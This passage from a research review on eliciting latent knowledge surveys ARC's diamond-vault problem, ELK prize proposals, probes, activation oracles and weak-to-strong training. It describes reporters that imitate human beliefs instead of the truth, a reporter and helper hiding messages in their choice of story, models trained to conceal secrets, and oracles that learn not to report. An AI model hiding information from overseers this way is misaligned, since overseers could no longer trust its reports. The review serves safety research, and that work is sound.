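This penalty applies to a reporter that always answers 50 per cent, since such a reporter works with every predictor. But the reporter could avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and then still answering 50 per cent.

If Christiano and colleagues had to act now, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. This seems sensible, since each penalty makes simulation harder in some situations. But it relies on the reporters disagreeing, and reporters that lack information about where the diamond was will all answer 50 per cent.

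### The ELK prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest that offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived its existing counterexamples and up to $50,000 for one that was new and promising or required a new idea to defeat. In a first round, ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. According to ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022), the contest received 197 proposals in all. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. It was pleased with the quality but had already considered most of the approaches.

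Several entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for varied answers. If the footage is the same whether or not a thief has taken the diamond, a human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while a direct translator gives different answers. But a reporter can get the same reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage. In the diamond example, the reward would discourage a constant answer of 50 per cent, but the reporter might instead say "gone" at random on half the nights, which would be no more accurate.

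Others proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors and penalising the change from each reporter to the next. Direct translation may be the simplest strategy for a weak predictor, and afterwards it might be easier to update the translator than to replace it. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may start forecasting in a completely different way. For example, the security model might first track thieves by their footsteps and later also learn to use voltages in the alarm wires. The reporter could keep translating what the model infers from footsteps and imitate a person for everything else. If the owner never disclosed the diamond's location, even the first reporter would answer 50 per cent, and training would not push later reporters to change that answer.

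In another proposal, the predictor describes the situation in human terms partway through its computation and passes the description to a second AI, which reasons as a person would and sends back its conclusions. An honest description might save the predictor work, but a description of what people would believe would not, because the predictor has already done the human reasoning behind it.

This could work well in the two-case example if the second AI knows where the diamond was. Suppose the next day's footage will show police if the real diamond is gone. The predictor can improve its forecast by telling the second AI which case the thief robbed and getting back whether the diamond is gone. But the predictor might do better by using the second AI for other calculations. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor describes an imaginary room with a computer running whatever calculation it needs.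 The second AI does the calculation to work out what happens next in the room, and the description has nothing to do with the real vault.

### A reporter that is useful to another AI

The largest group of prizewinners proposed training a second AI, the helper, to do a task using the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter according to how much those answers help. In the most common version, the helper guesses the predictor's internal activations. In others, it predicts later observations or acts in the world, such as by defending the sensors. The Alignment Research Center considers the idea most plausible if the helper has limited computing power. A reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers reveals something about that state, but a weak helper may be unable to work out what it reveals.

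Complementary information gives another reason to use a helper, one that ARC does not discuss. Suppose the helper knows where the diamond was and has to guess whether it is gone. An answer of "50 per cent" is useless to the helper, but being told which case the thief robbed lets it guess correctly every time. The training would therefore reward the reporter for passing on the fact that the owner needs, even though that fact alone gives no information about whether the diamond is gone.

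The table shows how often the helper guesses correctly if the camera shows the wrong case on 2 per cent of nights. In the last column, the developers judge the guess by the owner's labels, which come from the footage.

| What the reporter says | Helper doesn't know where the diamond was | Helper knows, judged by the truth | Helper knows, judged by the owner's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50 per cent" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
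| Which case the thief robbed | 50% | 100% | 98% |
| Which case the camera shows as robbed | 50% | 98% | 100% |

The proposal works here only if the helper has the owner's information. Without it, none of the three reports helps with this task. A helper that guesses activations would avoid this problem, because a report about the robbery reveals something about the predictor's state even if the helper doesn't know where the diamond was. But a report about the temperature in the gallery would also reveal something about that state, and the task would not favour reporting the fact the owner needs.

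The helper also needs a reliable score. If the score depends on the footage, the reporter does best by describing the footage, so training again favours the human simulator. The developers could instead wait to score until the owner comes home and has a jeweller examine the remaining stone. This would give correct scores on training nights, but a future plan might fool the jeweller too.

Using a person as the helper doesn't solve this problem. The Alignment Research Center points out that if the person has to predict later footage, a human simulator may be more useful than an honest reporter. The simulator already has information about what the footage will show, and it describes a world in which a person would expect that footage.

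The reporter and helper could get a perfect score by developing a private code. If the reporter may say only "gone" or "safe", it could say "gone" whenever the thief robs the left case and "safe" whenever the thief robs the right one. The helper would learn the code during training and always guess correctly. An owner who took the words literally would be wrong half the time.

This code also satisfies Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty, since the reporter assigns equal probability to "gone" and "safe". Complementary information gives the reporter more incentive to use such a code, because it gets no reward for stating the odds honestly.

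Asking which case the thief robbed removes this particular code, because labels from nights when people can tell what happened will fix the meaning of "left". But a reporter can hide information in many other places, such as by varying its phrasing without changing the meaning, or by giving arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. ARC considered these tricks so widely available that it gave only an honourable mention to a proposal they defeated.

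Better proposals removed variations in wording, allowed only a few possible answers, or required the answers to fit together. A reporter could get round these restrictions by choosing among complete stories that all fit the footage and using the choice as a message. Suppose the thief robs the left case but the camera shows the right one being robbed. The reporter answers "right", as the owner would, and adds that the thief was left-handed. The helper has learned that "left-handed" means the left case was robbed, while the owner sees nothing odd about the answer.

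Developers could stop asking about irrelevant details, but when someone may have tampered with the camera, the footage also leaves many relevant details open, including whether tampering occurred. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that encoding messages in whole stories might take too much computation to be practical. It counted this as a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to proposals that only this kind of encoding could defeat.

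The proposal therefore works best when the overseer holds a missing fact and can give it to the helper, which is the case researchers have studied least. Developers could also test for a private code by giving the reports to a new helper that knows where the diamond was but has never trained with the reporter. If the new helper did much worse than the old one, the words in the reports probably didn't have their ordinary meaning. The test still requires some nights when the developers know the truth and the footage is misleading.

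### Training on several levels of oversight

Some contest entries proposed extrapolating from the available labellers to better ones. In these proposals, each overseer in a sequence is more careful than the last, and their judgments eventually become correct. Developers train the reporter on labels from the overseers they have, tell it which overseer produced each label, and ask for the answer that a much more careful overseer would give. The Alignment Research Center worried that the reporter would instead learn how the training data was produced, and behave badly when asked about an overseer who could never have produced any of it.

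*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) describes two small experiments with a similar idea. Each training prompt includes a description of the evaluator in ordinary language. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training. The researchers compared this with training on the same data with either no descriptions or randomly assigned ones.

In the first experiment, on political bias, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, on articles written from four perspectives, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each article argued well for its own side and badly for the other. At test time, the prompt described an unbiased evaluator. The model then treated opposing requests even-handedly 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent without descriptions and 49.4 per cent with random ones.

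The original model scored 82.0 per cent before any of this training, though it refused requests more often. The biased data lowered the score considerably, and the descriptions recovered a little under half of the loss. The researchers warn that the grading model came from the same family as the model that wrote the training articles, so it may have favoured a familiar style.

In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, had to say whether a user had correctly added two one-digit numbers. If the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing, where $s$ measured the evaluator's suggestibility, which the prompt stated as a percentage. In training, $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and at test time the prompt gave it as zero.

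The model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent without descriptions. Its accuracy rose from 51.5 to 73.8 per cent. However, the method failed in three of nine training runs, where the model kept its original tendency to agree.

This was a fairly easy test of extrapolation. Whenever $s$ was below 1, about half the time, the correct answer already earned more than agreement, so the model had direct evidence that stricter evaluators reward the truth. The researchers also chose which version of each trained model to keep by testing the versions at $s = 0.25$, outside the training range. Developers couldn't do this on questions whose answers nobody knew.

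*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* considers a version of ARC's objection, in which a model may ignore the description of an ideal evaluator and think about the real evaluators instead. The researchers expect a model to take such descriptions at least partly at face value because the descriptions contain useful information, but they are uncertain. Both of their tasks also involve skills the model could plausibly have had before training.

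In the two-case example, the developers could state in the prompt whether the owner had checked only the camera or also the scale under each case. After training, they could describe an owner who knew which case the thief robbed. This might favour direct translation if the reporter also knew where the diamond was. If the reporter didn't know, describing a better-informed owner would not help, because the reporter still couldn't work out what that owner knew. The developers would do better to include the diamond's location in the description.

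### What became of ARC's programme

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or would at least understand what made it difficult. Christiano gave a 50 per cent chance that a solution that works in the worst case exists, and a 25 per cent chance of progress within a year that would change the overall outlook. ARC has not announced a solution.

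The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has changed its approach. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, describes a focus on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would. ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, even if it never does so in tests, and to train the model until that estimate is very low.

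The part of this work closest to ELK is mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons. The same account says that this work is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture. The account also calls the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good a real technical problem. A copy of ARC's website that the Longterm Wiki stored in April 2026 still refers readers to the 2021 ELK report for ARC's broader agenda.

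Christiano, who has since returned to lead ARC, estimates in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that it has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In a comment on that post, Christiano suggests asking how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. This would still miss a takeover that left investigators nothing to find. Christiano says that handling such cases will require a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, and that ARC has not worked on this much recently.

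An investigation would at least use what the overseer knows. At the museum, it would compare evidence of the robbery with the owner's memory of where the diamond was. But an estimator could predict the result only if someone had given it the information the owner remembered.

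## Reading knowledge from a model's internal states

Developers who don't trust a model's answers can look for its knowledge in its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. The impossibility theorem does not cover methods that use these internal computations. These methods work fairly well for some kinds of knowledge, even on models that researchers have trained to give wrong answers, but they cannot recover a fact the model never had.

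### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Most probes are linear. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, a linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and $b$, and leaves the model itself alone.

To build a probe for robberies of the left case, the owner would collect activations from nights when someone knows which case the thief robbed. Training then makes $p$ high for the left case and low for the right. A cruder method subtracts the average activations on right-case nights from the average on left-case nights and uses the difference as $w$.

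Both methods need labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which mostly does without them. It pairs each statement with its negation and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two, $p^+$ and $p^-$, minimise

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, since a probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy the first term. The hope was that a probe meeting both conditions would track truth.

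Too many properties other than truth satisfy the conditions that contrast-consistent search (CCS) places on a probe. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of whether most Westerners believe a sentence. Their earlier experiments also showed that CCS is unreliable on sentences rephrased with negations. And CCS doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so researchers still need some labels.

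The penalty for indecision becomes harmful when the overseer and the model hold complementary information. The security model's own probability that the diamond is gone is 0.5, and a probe that reports this accurately incurs a penalty of 0.25. A sufficiently flexible probe could reduce the penalty to zero by answering "gone" whenever the thief robbed the left case, but its consistent, confident answers would be wrong half the time.

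### Probes on models that give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe can find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. They fine-tuned 96 models, each on one of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition set, for example, models given the name "Bob" accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

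The main experiment trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This resembles the situation of an overseer who can check only simple cases, in which the model happens to be truthful. A probe can fit such training data either by tracking the correct answer or by predicting what the model will say. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes predicted what the model would say.

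Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance the probe recovered:

$$\frac{\text{probe's score} - \text{untruthful score}}{\text{truthful score} - \text{untruthful score}}.$$

On Bob's hard questions, the untruthful score was 0.53 and the truthful score was 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, which recovers 75 per cent of the gap between them. The best method recovered 89 per cent when the test questions were not harder than the training questions. CCS recovered 54 per cent on the hard questions, but only 15 per cent when the researchers trained it on all the questions, even though it was supposed to have the advantage of being able to learn from unlabelled hard questions.

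They also built an anomaly detector, which learned what the probes' outputs normally looked like on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual patterns. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without being trained on any of Bob's errors. These results are encouraging, but every model had been fine-tuned to answer correctly for Alice, and the truth may be harder to find in a model that was never trained to state it.

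*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes four datasets, one of which resembles the SmartVault more closely. In it, short Python programs simulate a vault containing a "Diamond" object, which a robber may remove. Three automatic measurements check whether the diamond is still there, and some programs fake all three. The researchers trained detectors using reliable labels for simple programs only, then tested whether the detectors could distinguish complicated programs in which the diamond was still there from those that faked the measurements.

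Four techniques beat the simple baselines on this dataset, but the results were less consistent elsewhere. On stories about an AI that had to make a profit, the best technique was a probe for signs of tampering, trained on cases where the measurements disagreed. Some other probes did worse than chance on the same stories, because the feature they had learned from simple stories tended to indicate the opposite in complicated ones. When the task was to judge whether code was correct, no technique closed much of the gap to a probe trained on the true labels.

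In nearly all these tests, the model's input and general knowledge were enough to work out the right answer. For example, anyone who can follow a Python program can tell whether it removes the diamond. The experiments therefore show how well probes can find $M$, the model's part of the information, when the question requires only $M$.

### Asking questions about activations

A probe answers only the question it was trained to answer, whereas an activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder symbols, and the researchers add the other model's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholders' positions. They trained it on about a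 million examples, which included questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words before or after the activations.

The oracle was tested on models with secrets, which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) designed for such tests in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. One type of model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another obeys coded instructions without revealing them, and a third uses its knowledge of the user's gender but denies having it. The oracle identified the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that read internal states. For the coded instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent.

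Letting the model finish a message that starts with words such as "My secret is:" sometimes worked better than reading its activations. Cywiński and colleagues got the instructions and the gender this way more than 90 per cent of the time. They explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations then. Similarly, a security model that has information about which case the thief robbed might not represent it while answering a question about the temperature. The owner should record activations while the model is doing something that requires the fact.

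Oracles also produce made-up answers, and Karvonen and colleagues did not train theirs to express uncertainty. Checking whether repeated answers agree helps screen these out. In a secret-word test in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Accepting an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised this to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of cases met that threshold.

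Another remedy uses the overseer's knowledge of the possible answers. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that when someone can list these in advance, having the oracle score each one gives higher accuracy and a more informative measure of confidence. The owner of two display cases can easily list them, since they are just "left" and "right".

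When an oracle finds nothing, an overseer can't tell from that alone whether the model lacks the fact or the oracle has failed to report it. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on the activations of models that were hiding a particular word, expecting the oracles to become specialists in that word. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle recovered the word 94 per cent of the time and the specially trained one only 35 per cent. A simple probe could still find the word inside the specially trained oracle, which had apparently learned not to report it.

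It is also unclear whether oracles reveal more than the model's input does. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on several common tests, a language model given only the input text did at least as well as methods that read activations. An overseer with no time to read the logs might still find an oracle useful, but an ordinary summary might help just as much.

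A summary has to get the details right, and methods for reading activations often get them wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) studies systems in which one model describes an activation in English and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions were good enough to identify which conversation an activation came from, but much less useful for telling a true account of the conversation from one with a detail or two changed. An AI judge using the descriptions got 12 per cent of the way from chance to a perfect ranking for one model and about 25 per cent for another, compared with at least 92 per cent when it could read the conversation.

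An overseer with complementary information often needs details of this kind. If a description is right that a thief came at night but names the wrong case, the owner will draw the wrong conclusion about the diamond. A probe may be safer when the question is known in advance. Denamganaï found that a linear probe could detect whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, while the written descriptions conveyed little of this.

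*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to report on its internal states. Like an oracle, this persona can report only information the model has.

### What the model never had

A model's activations depend only on its weights and its input. Let $M$ be everything relevant that the model has received, in training or since, and suppose it has received nothing about $O$, the case that holds the real diamond. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that processing a signal can't add information to it. In the two-case example, this gives

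$$I(h;Y) \leq I(M;Y) = 0, \qquad I(h;Y \mid O) \leq I(M;Y \mid O) = 1.$$

The first inequality means that the activations alone contain no information about whether the diamond is gone, however good the probe or oracle. The second does not rule out a complete answer if the owner combines the activations with $O$. Denamganaï uses the same theorem to limit what a description of an activation can convey. The application to an overseer's private information and the examples below are original to this report.

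Suppose the owner trains a linear probe on the labels "gone" and "safe", but chooses where to put the diamond by tossing a coin, so nothing in the activations predicts the labels. With 4,096 activations per night and only 1,000 nights, the probe can still fit almost any set of labels perfectly. It will be right only half the time on new nights, so the owner needs to test it on nights it wasn't trained on.

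The result can be more misleading if the owner favours one case. Suppose the diamond is in the left case on 80 per cent of nights, and the model doesn't know this. The probe will learn to answer "gone" when the left case is robbed and "safe" when the right one is, and it will be correct 80 per cent of the time, even on new nights. Because it has learned the owner's habit from the labels, its accuracy will fall to 20 per cent if the owner later starts using the right case on 80 per cent of nights.

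Adding $O$ to the inputs of a linear probe doesn't solve this, because a weighted sum can't represent how the diamond's location reverses the meaning of a robbery. The owner could instead group the training nights by where the diamond was and train a separate probe on each group. Within each group, the labels depend only on which case the owner thinks the thief robbed, so both probes can learn to detect this.

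Labeling the robbed case directly is simpler. Either way, a probe could learn what the camera showed instead of whether there was a robbery, as a reporter could. But the quirky models give some reason to hope that probes trained on trustworthy nights will track the robbery.

A method that uses the correct answer in its search may even find knowledge the model doesn't have. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage procedure. The first stage compares the model's activations on the question followed by the correct answer with its activations on the question followed by wrong answers, and picks out the features that differ. The second keeps the features that make the correct answer more likely when strengthened. The third strengthens those features and records what the model says.

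On Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, MechELK elicited the right answer to 82.3 per cent of questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 74.2 per cent for CCS. MechELK scored 83.1 per cent and CCS 76.8 per cent on a set of quirky-model questions, and 81.2 and 67.3 per cent respectively on scenarios meant to represent deceptive models. Park and colleagues attribute 42 per cent of the failures they analysed to knowledge spread over several layers, and only 11 per cent to the model lacking the knowledge.

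These scores are weak evidence that the method can answer questions whose answers nobody knows, because its first two stages need the correct answer. To use it on the diamond, someone would have to supply the answer "gone". The method would then look for features that make the model more likely to say "gone" and strengthen them, and any language model probably has such features. The model would say "gone", and the method would count this as latent knowledge even if the model did not know where the diamond was.

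### Finding facts nobody asked about

Probes work best on questions the model could answer from its own information, such as which case the thief robbed, whether the camera froze, or whose badge opened a door. The overseer can then add what the model lacks. This doesn't solve cases like the former cleaner's badge at the museum, which the owner doesn't think to ask about.

Probes help here because they take little compute to run. The owner could train one to detect staff entering a gallery at night, apply it to several thousand door events, and compare the results with the staff records. The comparison would reveal the former cleaner. The owner has to realise that staff movements might matter, but doesn't have to think of this cleaner. If the logs list every badge, an ordinary database search would work just as well. A probe is more useful when the model has inferred who was present from footage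 or sound.

Other methods work when the overseer has less idea of what to look for. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" The answers helped an auditing system identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. The owner could similarly compare the model's activations on the night of the robbery with those on an ordinary night. Bauer and colleagues think oracles are most useful for open-ended questions like these, including why a model abandoned a line of reasoning.

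Cywiński and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how active they were, giving less weight to those that are active all the time. Such a ranking can alert the overseer to an unexpected fact. Anomaly detectors similarly flag whole episodes as unusual.

These searches mostly pick out what is unusual by the model's standards. The badge event isn't unusual, so it would probably rank low. The owner might do better by giving a copy of the model one private fact at a time and using a probe to check whether any event now looks suspicious. Once given the fact that the cleaner had left, the copy should represent the badge event differently. None of these experiments tested this method. It would take a lot of compute with many facts, and it would miss dangers that become visible only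 when the model is given two facts together.

### Whether a probe's output is a belief

A probe can test a model for honesty only if the probe's output reflects what the model believes, and some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that language models believe anything. A common argument is that such a model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people track the truth about at least some things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text, though Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that current models do.

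A more practical objection is that a probe may track something that coincides with truth. Researchers have to test probes on settled facts, and nearly every settled fact is also widely accepted and easy to look up. Herrmann and Levinstein found that one set of probes was more than 80 per cent accurate on simple factual sentences but only 40 to 60 per cent once the tests included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

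They propose four standards for deciding whether an internal representation is enough like a belief to deserve the name:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it treats equivalent sentences alike and roughly obeys logic and probability.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when deciding what to say.

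Each of these standards is a matter of degree. There is already some weak evidence against uniformity, since the direction in activation space that separates true from false statements can differ between positive and negated statements about the same cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that if nothing in a model meets the standards, it may not be helpful to talk about the model's beliefs.

The probe that learned the owner's habit is accurate, but it doesn't report what the model believes. It is right about the diamond 80 per cent of the time, while the model, which doesn't know the habit, gives a probability of 50 per cent. A test of use could reveal this mismatch. If the owner changed the activations that the probe reads, the model might change its answer about which case the thief robbed, but it should still say that the diamond is equally likely to be gone or safe.

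The owner may not care whether the model has beliefs, as long as something in its activations reliably indicates which case the thief robbed. But it matters if the owner wants to accuse the model of lying, because the 80 per cent probe would often seem to show that the model was hiding an answer it never had.

Judging a probe by its accuracy can also lead an owner to reject a good one. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate, but decided that this was too hard to test. When the owner and the model hold complementary information, the model's beliefs can be reasonable but inaccurate. A probe that correctly read the security model's belief about the diamond would always output 50 per cent, and an owner who judged it by accuracy would reject it. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard avoids this mistake if the owner tests the probe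 only on questions where the model should know the answer, but choosing those questions requires some idea of what the model hasn't been told.

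## Training one model on another model's labels

Developers can fine-tune a model on an overseer's imperfect labels instead of reading the model's activations. They hope the model becomes more accurate than the overseer. Researchers usually study this by replacing the overseer with a small language model and using questions with known answers. Fine-tuning a stronger model on a weaker model's labels is called weak-to-strong training.

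### The elicitation account

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed this setup at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model (the student) on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on true labels, to estimate the best it could do. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

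$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with true labels} - \text{weak supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time, a student trained on its labels 80 per cent, and the same student trained on true labels 90 per cent, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model roughly as capable as GPT-2 supplied the labels. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80 per cent. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40 per cent from supervisors closer to their own size. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only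 about 10 per cent.

Burns and colleagues explained these gains as elicitation. A model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether the code follows the user's instructions, so the labels only have to indicate which of its existing abilities to use. One of their checks supports this explanation. Five examples can't teach a model much, but with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many of the language tasks as they did after fine-tuning.

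The student could also learn to imitate its supervisor, as the human simulator does. Burns and colleagues expect that a student with unlimited data would imitate its supervisor perfectly and have a PGR of zero. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. But larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have good representations of human behaviour, which may make people easier for them to imitate than small models were for these students.

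### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

The elicitation account implies that the supervisor knows little that the student doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, suspected that part of the student's gain comes from what only the supervisor knows. If so, students should gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own.

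Testing this requires a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, since two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel and colleagues introduced Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For $N$ questions $x$ with options $a$,

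$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sum_a p_1(a \mid x)\,p_2(a \mid x).$$

The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and question $x$ has $k_x$ options,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{1}{k_x - 1}.$$

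Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions with full confidence, and each gets 80 right. Unrelated models would agree on about 65 questions, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3 \approx 0.653$. If these two agree on 90, their CAPA is $(0.9 - 0.653)/(1 - 0.653) \approx 0.71$, and if they agree on only 70, it is about 0.13. If the models also give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, at least one is right on 85 questions in the first case and 95 in the second, so each model in the less similar pair has more to learn from the other's labels.

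CAPA measures complementary knowledge only in the broad sense and can miss informational complements altogether. In the two-case example, the owner and the model each give a probability of 50 per cent every night. Their observed and expected agreement are both 0.5, so their CAPA is zero, the same as for two parties who knew nothing.

### What the weak supervisor contributes

Goel and colleagues paired each of four weak models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, with each of three strong models, with 7 to 9 billion. They trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks with two possible answers each, which made 180 training runs. In each pair, they fine-tuned the weak model on true labels for half of the training data, then trained the strong model on the weak model's labels for the other half.

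Students gained more accuracy on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity, as measured by CAPA, and accuracy gain was −0.85. It shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, but remained statistically significant. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between model pairs on the same task, so the 180 runs are closer to 15 independent comparisons, and some other property of the tasks might explain the pattern. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established causation.

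They tested the source of the gains more directly by training each strong model separately on true labels, to draw out as much of its knowledge as possible. They then sorted the test questions by whether this elicited model and the weak supervisor each answered correctly. The shares of questions in the table are rough calculations from their average accuracies.

| Weak supervisor | Elicited strong model | Approximate share of questions | Accuracy after weak-to-strong training |
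|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 71.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | 12% |

Goel and colleagues attribute the student's correct answers to elicitation when only the elicited model was right, and to knowledge passed on by the supervisor when only the supervisor was right. They treat the 12 per cent in the last row as mostly noise, because just training on a different random half of the data changed about 11 per cent of predictions.

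The 42.2 per cent is well above that level, but the comparison probably overstates how much knowledge was transferred. Questions that both models got wrong are likely to be harder than those the weak model got right, so retraining alone might correct more errors on the easier questions. A better comparison would be to train a second strong model on different true labels and count how often it corrects the same errors.

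Even taken at face value, transfer contributed much less than elicitation in these experiments. The students got 72 per cent right in a group containing a tenth of the questions, and 42 per cent right in a group containing about 3 per cent. Yet on the training examples, their accuracy in the two groups was similar, at 56 and 59 per cent. The students seem to have learned what their supervisors knew about particular examples but applied it less well to new ones.

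The strong models began with an average accuracy of 75.1 per cent and gained 7.4 points from weak-to-strong training. Training on true labels instead gained them 11.2 points, which earlier work had treated as the ceiling. Counting every question that either the supervisor or the elicited model got right raises the ceiling to 14.1 points.

This higher figure only approximates the accuracy of a pooled answer. Reaching it would require knowing which model to trust whenever they disagreed, which may be impossible. But it leaves out questions that the models could answer only together, like the owner's question about the diamond.

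Both models in these experiments also read the same questions. The student could use what the supervisor added on new questions, so it must have been fairly general, such as a pattern the supervisor had learned from its own training labels. That rules out facts such as the result of the owner's daily coin toss.

### Gains that need no extra knowledge

The theoretical analysis in *Discrepancies are Virtue* suggests that a student can benefit from differing from its supervisor even if the supervisor has no extra information. In this analysis, a weak supervisor trained on limited data makes random errors. Part of this error involves features that the student doesn't use, so it acts as noise and averages out over many labels. The less the two models' features overlap, the more of the error averages out. Tests on predicting people's ages from photographs fit this account. It could explain at least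 part of the correlation that Goel and colleagues found.

A student can also outperform a supervisor that has overfitted its training data, because the student's training may reduce the overfitting. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for a simple linear model. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse small image networks and find that, with plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. Burns and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall in accuracy.

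The elicitation account has theoretical support too. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study a two-layer network whose pretraining has narrowed the feature needed for a task to a small set of possible directions, but hasn't identified the right one. They prove that labels from a weak specialist let the network find the right direction. The number of examples required depends on the size of that small set, not on the much larger input space.

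Awano and Suzuki call this eliciting latent knowledge, but the supervisor's labels also show the student which direction is correct, which it didn't already know. The difference between elicitation and teaching is therefore partly a matter of degree.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

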